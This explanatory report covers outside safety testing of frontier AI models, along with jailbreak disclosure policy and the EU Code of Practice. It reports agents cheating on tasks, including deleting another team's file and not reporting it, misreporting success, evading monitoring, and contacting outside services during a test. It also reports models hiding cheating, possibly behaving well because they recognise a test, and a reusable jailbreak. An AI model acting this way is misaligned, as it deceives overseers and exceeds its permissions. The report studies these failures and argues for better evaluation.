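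Safety researchers can use the same freedom to measure what a model can do once it no longer refuses. CAISI chose to test GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place. This probably did not lower the model's hacking scores much, because it did not refuse hacking tasks, but a copy modified to stop refusing might score higher in biology.

### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The hosted model was already public, but Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, which it could not recall once released.

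The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. They also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is the source for the leading American models' average ExploitBench score.

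| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete simulated attacks | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the American models, which the institutes again tested without their system-level filters. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points on this test mean little, but the gaps between K3 and the other models are larger. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

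They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. K3 completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, but people who run the weights can make as many attempts as they can pay for. Four closed models could already complete the simulation, though their public versions have filters. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm.

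Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as planned (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The assessment contained no recommendation about the release, and its main finding, that K3 was far behind the leading models, was reassuring. The finding about safeguards might have justified a delay, but there is no sign that it changed Moonshot's plans.

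Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model on October 24, it said it had removed cybersecurity-related data from the training while keeping general coding skills. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. The July assessment may have influenced this decision, but so may other pressures, such as the export controls on some AI hacking tools that China had proposed a week earlier. The weights were out by November 5, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release.

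Four days later, FAR.AI published its test of the new model, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% with a short, reusable jailbreak, which worked in every domain tested, including cyber. This shows that the model's refusals are easy to overcome. It does not refute Moonshot's claim to have reduced the model's hacking ability, because a jailbreak can make a model comply with hacking requests without giving it knowledge it never learned.

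Outsiders can check Moonshot's claim by running K3 and K3.1 Pro on the same hacking tests. They would also have to train K3.1 Pro on the kind of data Moonshot left out, then measure how much of the hacking ability returns and what the training costs. Retraining might be cheap because Moonshot kept the coding skills that hacking depends on, and attackers can download the same weights and try it.

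## Repeating developers' results through public access

Outsiders can retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro but not a hosted model, so claims about what a hosted model can do and how it tends to behave are harder to check. They can rerun the developer's test with the same tasks and scoring to see whether they get the same result, or test the same claim with different tasks, as SecureBio did when it gave o3 a harder version of the virology test. When a developer has published nothing about a model's safety, outsiders can measure whatever they think customers need to know, but they have no official result to compare with theirs.

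### Rerunning the developer's test

Published reruns of a system card's safety tests through an ordinary API account appear to be very rare. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2, but on science and mathematics questions rather than safety tests, and it had the model's weights.

Developers generally do not publish the harmful requests they test with, and they run some tests on versions of a model that customers cannot use. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests may lose their account, and a rerun that only confirms a published number attracts little attention. Developers also promise little help. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's safety framework half marks for third-party replication because the company commits to publishing material about its tests but does not require anyone to repeat them.

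Even ordinary capability tests are hard to repeat from published information. *Evaluation Cards* examined 5,079 reported results on MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Of the 401 models with a score, only 12 had results from both the developer and an outsider. Another proposal with a similar name, *EvalCards* (2025), asks developers to state basic facts, such as which languages they tested and whether a test used images as well as text.

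A rerun in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to store test results in a common format, shows how such comparisons can go wrong. The researchers reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's public test suite, and compared each score with the official record. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from Pythia, an open-weight model, were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Someone who compared only the averages might have attributed the small gap to chance and missed that the original run had failed. The researchers could not always find the cause of a mismatch, because the records sometimes lacked details of how the original testers had run the model.

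Chance can also move a score by several points. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant gives the model 0.943 on requests about extremism, compared with 1.000 for the previous model in the series. OpenAI marks statistically significant changes in its table, and this drop is not marked. The previous model had no failures, so six by GPT-5.5 Instant would have been significant at the usual 5% level in the test OpenAI used. GPT-5.5 Instant therefore failed at most five times, which means the set had no more than about 90 requests. On a set of that size, three different results change the score by more than three points, so an outside tester who got 0.91 would not have shown that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

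### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Outsiders more often test a claim with their own methods. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* opened to the public in December 2026. The company writes its own safety tests for the tracker, runs new models on them and publishes the results. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior usually called reward hacking.

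According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

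OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so small differences between the best models mean little. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. It would score 4% if it cheated every time on one scenario and never elsewhere, which would be more predictable than occasional cheating on all of them. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place is uncertain, but the whole interval is far below the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

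Like CAISI's PortBench, the benchmark is private, so other testers cannot repeat it or check it for mistakes. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. OpenAI, whose model came first, worked with Gray Swan on tests for an earlier system card. This makes a second measurement by another tester more valuable, though it is not evidence of bias.

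Other researchers have measured cheating in different situations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in its own tests of hacking skill. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports the institute's rates for five models, the highest being GPT-5.4's, at 67 of 475 runs. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organization Transluce. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents could see one another's work.

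| Source | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks in staged scenarios | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model |
| UK AISI | Tests of hacking skill | Attempted cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model |
| Zhang | Real coding work | Severe misreporting of success in about 2% of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% |
| Vaid | Agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted | Cheating by 94% of agents |

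The agents in Vaid's last group rarely cheated when they worked alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on its situation, and a developer and an outsider can report very different rates without either being wrong. Anthropic earlier claimed that Mythos 5.1 worked around filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Gray Swan's 4.1% cheating rate for Fable 5.2 does not refute that claim, because Anthropic's figure covers an earlier version and counts single responses in its staff's daily work, while Gray Swan counts whole runs of staged tasks and defines cheating more broadly.

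### GPT-4.1, a model released without a report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, saying it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the launch among several OpenAI decisions that worried safety experts that spring, including the release of its Deep Research tool before the tool's safety report.

Eight days later, the security company SplxAI, which would later test GPT-5 under the name SPLX, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025). The company built a financial adviser chatbot and gave it written security rules. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on the chatbot in 11 categories, including leaks of confidential data, harmful content and talk unrelated to finance. It did this once with GPT-4.1 and once with the older GPT-4o, using both through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

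CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o (three times as often, in another passage) under rules written for GPT-4o. OpenAI had advised customers to give GPT-4.1 more explicit instructions. When SplxAI edited the rules accordingly, GPT-4.1 still failed about three times as often as GPT-4o. It did much better after the researchers wrote new rules from scratch, which took four to five hours.

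The test is good evidence of what would happen to a company that switched models but kept its old instructions, as many probably did. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 was less safe in general, because SplxAI had written the first set of rules for the other model. Some of the failures, such as mentioning a competitor, would annoy a bank but not endanger anyone. SplxAI also kept its full list of scenarios private and sells protection against these attacks.

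When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, the company cited passages about severe harms in its safety framework and a 2023 statement that it would prioritize testing for models more powerful than the current frontier. This explains why OpenAI published no card but does not address SplxAI's finding.

Other outsiders found problems, but their results are difficult to combine. Lakera's *GPT-4.1 Risk Report* (2025) gave the model a risk score of 71.62 on the security company's own scale, which does not convert into SplxAI's failure rates. *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* describes research led by Owain Evans that found more misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 than from GPT-4o, but only after the researchers had trained the model further on insecure code. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, tested several of its models in an exchange between the two companies and found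 that GPT-4.1 was willing to cooperate with misuse. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model", as VentureBeat reported. Anthropic's finding concerns a different kind of behavior from SplxAI's.

In May 2025, OpenAI opened a website for safety results, including some for GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. This gave outside testers official figures to compare with their own, about a month after customers had started using the model. They had no such figures for Grok 4, which xAI released that July, because the company claimed to have tested it internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). An outside test of such a model can warn customers, but it cannot show that the developer's own results were wrong.

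### Why an outsider may get a different score

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outsider with an API account gets 10%. The gap could come from any step of the test, including which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that GPT-5.1 Auto sends each query to whichever model suits it best. A tester can avoid this by choosing a specific model, but Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed model without notice. Developers also update models during a test, which invalidates the results collected so far. The tool stampr-AI checks for such changes by comparing a model's "fingerprints" over time.

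Connection problems also make testing harder. Brundage and colleagues list very low request limits, API faults that appear only after hours of testing, and requests to large, slow models that time out. New settings for how long a model reasons can also break a tester's software without warning. If the tester counts every missing answer as a failure, the model will look weaker than it is.

Even when the right model responds, it may refuse the task, or a filter may block the request. In its guidance for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks them to report how many refusals affected a result. Testers can do this when the model refuses openly, but it is harder when a filter passes the request to an older model without telling them, because that model's failure looks like any other.

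The harness can account for much of the gap. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important information from earlier steps as the record of the work grows. A tester without compaction would underestimate the model. OpenAI asks outsiders who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, since users are likely to work with it.

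A test's token budget limits how much text the model can read and write while it works. When UK AISI raised the budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. With a 59% gain, a tester limited to the smaller budget would report a score about 37% lower for the same model. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even UK AISI had not found the limit of what the models could do.

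Faulty tasks can raise or lower a score. If a task has a wrong answer key, a missing file or an unreliable service, a capable model will fail it. If the model saw the answer in training or can find it online, it will pass without the skill the task is meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. If a developer removes faulty tasks and an outsider keeps them, they will get different scores on what looks like the same benchmark.

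Cheating can inflate a score even when the tasks are sound. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that it can complete with a given reliability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's guidance. The lower estimate is the safer measure of demonstrated skill, although GPT-5.4 might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on if it had not found a shortcut.

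Broken tasks may also encourage cheating. In one UK AISI test, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way to finish it. It wrote and ran code that contacted services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert. Testers can miss less dramatic cases. The institute found that models do not always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their reasoning does not reveal every case. The language model that reviews the runs can also miss some, so the institute treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

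Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to remove the ability or cancel its release. GPT-5.5 showed almost no sign of underperforming on purpose, scoring 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it had recognized a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% in comparison samples without those consequences. The high scores may therefore show honest effort, or only that GPT-5.5 behaves well when it suspects it is being tested.

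Customers usually see at most a summary of a closed model's reasoning, so a tester with an ordinary account could have repeated Apollo's questions and got the same scores without learning of any reason to doubt them.

### What a success proves and what a failure does not

To refute a developer's claim that a model cannot do a task, an outside tester has to get the model to do it and rule out cheating, answers the model had already seen, and the tester's own help with the hard part. Filters, a small budget or a poor harness do not weaken a successful result, because they would have made success less likely.

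A model can pose a risk even if its low benchmark score makes it look harmless. If it solves a task in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, anyone who can easily check whether an attempt worked would pay $400 on average for a success. OpenAI's guidance recommends reporting this expected cost along with the success rate.

A failure through the API is much weaker evidence, but it is stronger if the tester shows that refusals were rare, tries several harnesses and finds that performance stops improving as the budget grows. A tester can also check the setup by first reproducing one of the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. For the most dangerous subjects, these precautions may not help unless someone can turn off the filters.

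### When a developer's objection is fair

A developer that disputes an outside result often has a good point about method, but the objection is fair only if it could explain an error in the direction the developer alleges. Complaining about a weak harness is reasonable when an outsider reports that a model is less capable than its developer says. Z.ai could reasonably make this complaint about CAISI's coding scores, since CAISI said that its setup tends to give lower ones. The complaint is an excuse when an outsider has shown a dangerous ability that the developer denied, because a better harness would only have made the model look more dangerous.

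A developer can reasonably object that a model's success came from cheating or contaminated tasks, and METR's revision for GPT-5.4 shows how much such objections can matter. But the developer should identify the particular runs or tasks so that the tester can remove them and recalculate the score. Outside testers who keep their tasks private, as Gray Swan does, need to give the developer enough detail to make such an objection.

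Developers can fairly object that a test of a claim about behavior does not resemble real use. Anthropic could say this of Gray Swan's scenarios, but the objection would be stronger if Anthropic described the work behind its own 0.01% figure well enough for outsiders to build similar tasks. Studies of real sessions, such as Zhang's, are less open to this objection, although they cover only the users whose sessions the researchers could obtain.

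A developer may also respond that it has since changed the model. This is useful for customers to know, but a later change does not make a claim from launch day true. If the developer keeps the old version available, the tester can run both versions and see whether the change fixed the problem.

Testers can settle some objections by experiment. OpenAI's advice to give more explicit instructions offered a possible defense of GPT-4.1, so SplxAI tested that advice. Editing the old rules did not help, but writing new ones did, so the defense was partly right. It was less convincing because, according to SplxAI, OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention that customers needed to change their instructions.

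Developers should also meet the standards they set for others. In its guidance, OpenAI asks outsiders to report the exact system tested, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and their checks for cheating. Reed and colleagues reviewed three developers' reports in 2025, including OpenAI's, and found that none described elicitation in full. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for the "pro" setting, which uses more computing power for each answer, because it considered the standard setting's results strong proxies. If an outsider found a problem only in the pro setting, OpenAI could not fairly dismiss it by citing tests of the standard one.

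OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, but much of its guidance would make the models look more dangerous, since it asks for stronger harnesses and larger budgets. The guidance also warns that testers can overstate a risk by giving an attacker an unrealistically large budget. That objection is fair if the developer says what budget a real attacker would have and why. The guidance does not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, so a developer that disputes a result like Gray Swan's has no agreed standard to cite. If Gray Swan were willing to share its scenarios, the developer could still run them with its own preferred setup and publish the transcripts.

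## Permission to test and channels for reporting faults

Most tests of a hosted model require an account, which the developer can close. To find out whether a model will help with a weapon or a cyberattack, a tester has to ask for that help, which developers' usage policies generally forbid. A tester who finds a fault needs somewhere to report it, and may have to promise not to tell anyone else.

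### What usage policies forbid

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven AI companies. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and did not make clear when research was exempt. These terms gave the companies grounds to close a tester's account without explanation or to sue the tester.

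OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But the researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing research in the public interest. They kept most details private to protect those people, so readers cannot judge whether the suspensions were reasonable. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen's account without warning. Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem".

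Even a rarely enforced rule can discourage testing, because many researchers need the same account for the rest of their work. Longpre and colleagues found that some testers had an incentive to study milder problems than the ones that worried them most. Much of the research also focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which testers can run on their own computers without an account. These observations come from informal conversations among people who did such research, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred entirely. A closed model may have few published jailbreaks because its developer's terms discourage testing, rather than because its safeguards are strong.

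### The call for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith. Many companies make this promise to people who look for ordinary security flaws. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had kept the pledge, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor that also covered safety research.

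The paper behind the letter proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers for hacking or for breaking digital locks on copyrighted work if they followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

Attackers could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues would make the legal promise depend on what people did rather than who they were. Researchers would have to report faults promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A court could check afterward whether they had met these conditions. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to ban an account while a researcher's requests still look just like an attacker's. Longpre and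 colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals. Vetting would prevent more mistaken bans than appeals would, but a company could choose only friendly partners to do it.

A safe harbor has other limits. A company cannot waive criminal law, which in some countries prohibits requests for certain kinds of content. The model's filters also stay on, so a safe harbor does little for anyone measuring what the model can do.

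In 2024, safe harbors mostly covered security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. OpenAI extended its own to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, who found the extension's scope unclear. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider ending this kind of discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

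Participants at a workshop later that year called for standard reports of AI flaws, programs at AI companies to receive them, and better ways of sharing them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), has the support of HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programs for developers and would gain customers if they followed the paper's advice. In Cohen and Sherrets' *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, HackerOne also backed stronger legal protection for researchers.

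Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) brought the idea into state policy in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. They argued that thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any developer could employ, and that this group is more diverse and independent. For most major models, they wrote, the main obstacle was a lack of permission, not a lack of access. They presented a safe harbor as a way to get more evidence about risks but did not endorse any particular bill. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang had also worked on the 2024 document, so the report was not a fully independent confirmation of its argument.

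When Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has jailbroken several developers' models, reviewed the situation in August 2026, researchers still had reason to worry. Requests for harmful outputs still broke developers' usage policies. Developers' safe harbors might not apply to jailbreaks, because developers often excluded jailbreaks from the accompanying security programs.

### Where a tester can report a jailbreak

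Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounty programs that pay people for finding jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they find. The table shows the routes as of August 2026.

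| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Terms or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (cyber, Fable 5) | A program open to anyone | No NDA and no payment; finders may tell other affected developers, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic (weapons listed above) | A bounty for accepted applicants | An NDA that forbids disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
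| OpenAI (weapons listed above) | A bounty for accepted applicants | An NDA that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | A feedback button or a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
| xAI | A general safety email address | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty |
| Meta | None in its program for security flaws | Jailbreaks excluded |

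Anthropic opened its cyber program after the US government directive on Fable 5. Gleave and Barton-Cooper infer that Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biology because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. Another possible reason is that defenders can use a report of a software flaw to fix the software but can do little with a biology jailbreak. But that would not explain why Anthropic restricts disclosure of biology jailbreaks it has already fixed.

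Google says a disclosure program is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about the fixes, it would benefit from knowing which jailbreaks work.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that Google's security program covers three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends the fourth, content violations, to other channels. It also found that the ordinary security programs at OpenAI and Anthropic allow some public disclosure, so the strict secrecy of their weapons bounties does not apply to all their programs.

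Many of the researchers consulted for the survey did not know these channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Anonymity may not protect someone who tested a hosted model, because the developer can search its logs for the account that used the reported method.

Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's email address in October 2025, with screenshots of several dangerous answers. One screenshot showed redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. This is one person's account, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) may have acted on the report without answering. But Barton-Cooper could not tell whether anyone had read it, and so could not judge when it would be safe to publish.

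Fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove that a developer was negligent. They also cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability for mass harm as evidence that developers worry about liability, though OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony shows a general concern about liability, but it doesn't show that this concern led xAI or any other developer to ignore a report.

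### How much should stay secret?

Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want more disclosure, but they consider it unsafe to post powerful jailbreaks on social media. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models.

The danger justifies delaying disclosure, and perhaps keeping the exact prompts and answers secret permanently. It is a poor argument for Anthropic's ban on disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without consent. A small change might revive an old jailbreak, or the method might still work on another company's model, but testers could withhold the method and still report that someone got past the safeguards.

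Readers of a system card need to know that fact. Suppose a card says that testers found no universal jailbreak, and a bounty participant finds one a month later. Under the NDA, the participant cannot correct the public record without the company's consent. The company can then fix the fault and leave readers believing that the safeguards held. OpenAI has shown it can disclose such failures safely by publishing the AI Security Institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol.

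Secrecy can also make people less safe. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but the bounty NDAs do not clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies. Their models can remain exposed after the first company has fixed its own.

Some capable testers may also stay away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own faults. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, though a few comments are too little evidence to estimate how many people refused to take part. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. However, its open cyber program does not pay, and its weapons bounty pays only testers who agree to secrecy.

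### Embargoes and a clearing house

Software companies and security researchers settled a similar dispute with limited embargoes, under which whoever finds a flaw keeps it private for a few months while the company fixes it, then publishes it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want AI companies to adopt this practice. An NDA could still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the fault or the embargo had ended. They could also tell governments and other affected developers about the fault at any time. An embargo is less useful for open-weight models, because the jailbreak will still work on downloaded copies after the embargo ends.

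Gleave and Barton-Cooper also want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the override in published statistics. Someone who found a jailbreak could then show, without revealing how it worked, that the developer had underrated it.

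One longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house that would receive reports all year. It would grade them, alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and help the people who made the reports publish their findings after an embargo. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took. Outsiders currently lack this information about the reports developers receive.

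The clearing house's stock of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves, and developers might gain influence over its grading because they would pay for its bounties. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged for its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the public to know how much the members use this arrangement.

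### FLARE-AI and the CERT Coordination Center

FLARE-AI is an open-source website for reporting AI faults. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Users first state whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, which can be illegal even to possess, the site directs them to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it shows only the questions relevant to their case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

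The site then produces a file that other organizations' software can read. By default, it does not store the report on a server, which avoids creating a central collection of reports on unfixed faults. The finder can download the file or choose who should receive it, and the site suggests recipients based on the models involved. The site's designers estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) that filling out separate forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

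One place testers could report faults is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The center receives reports through VINCE, its online system. Its experts and the university's AI security response team review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to the university, the center can also assign a flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. That could give a developer a reason to respond, because ignoring the report would not keep the flaw secret.

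When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. It does not protect testers from losing their accounts, release them from NDAs or require a developer to respond. In the *FLARE-AI* paper, Longpre and colleagues say safe harbors remain essential. Its designers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

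### What the EU Code promises outside evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than these proposals in some ways, because it covers access as well as protection. Companies can sign it to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has separate rules for testing before and after release. Both sets of rules concern "systemic risks", which include weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

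Before release, a company must test the model itself and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators should get enough information, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for most tests. This fits the AI Security Institute's estimate of several weeks for its most thorough work.

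There are two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

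After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where available. This access would remove some of the main obstacles to testing through an ordinary account. The exception for similar or safer models applies here too. A company can also provide access by releasing the weights, so developers of open-weight models already meet part of this requirement.

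The company may not retaliate against these evaluators, through legal action or technical measures, for testing or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks), except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. This limit is shorter than the 90 days that security researchers usually allow.

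This protection is narrower than the safe harbor that researchers requested in 2024. It covers evaluators the company has given access to, and the company writes the selection criteria, which it must publish. Someone who opens an ordinary account and finds a jailbreak does not clearly qualify. The passage also does not name an independent judge to decide whether an evaluator broke the conditions.

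### Whom the Code binds, and who follows it

Signing the Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), the Code as a whole had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed. Those companies must still obey the AI Act if it applies to their models, but can show compliance in other ways.

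Signatories have a practical reason to keep their promises. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained powers on August 2, 2026 to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

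Outsiders can only partly judge how well companies comply. Signatories must describe how outside evaluations influenced their decisions, but those descriptions go in reports to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, but its evidence dates from before the Commission's new powers took effect and also covers companies that had not signed.

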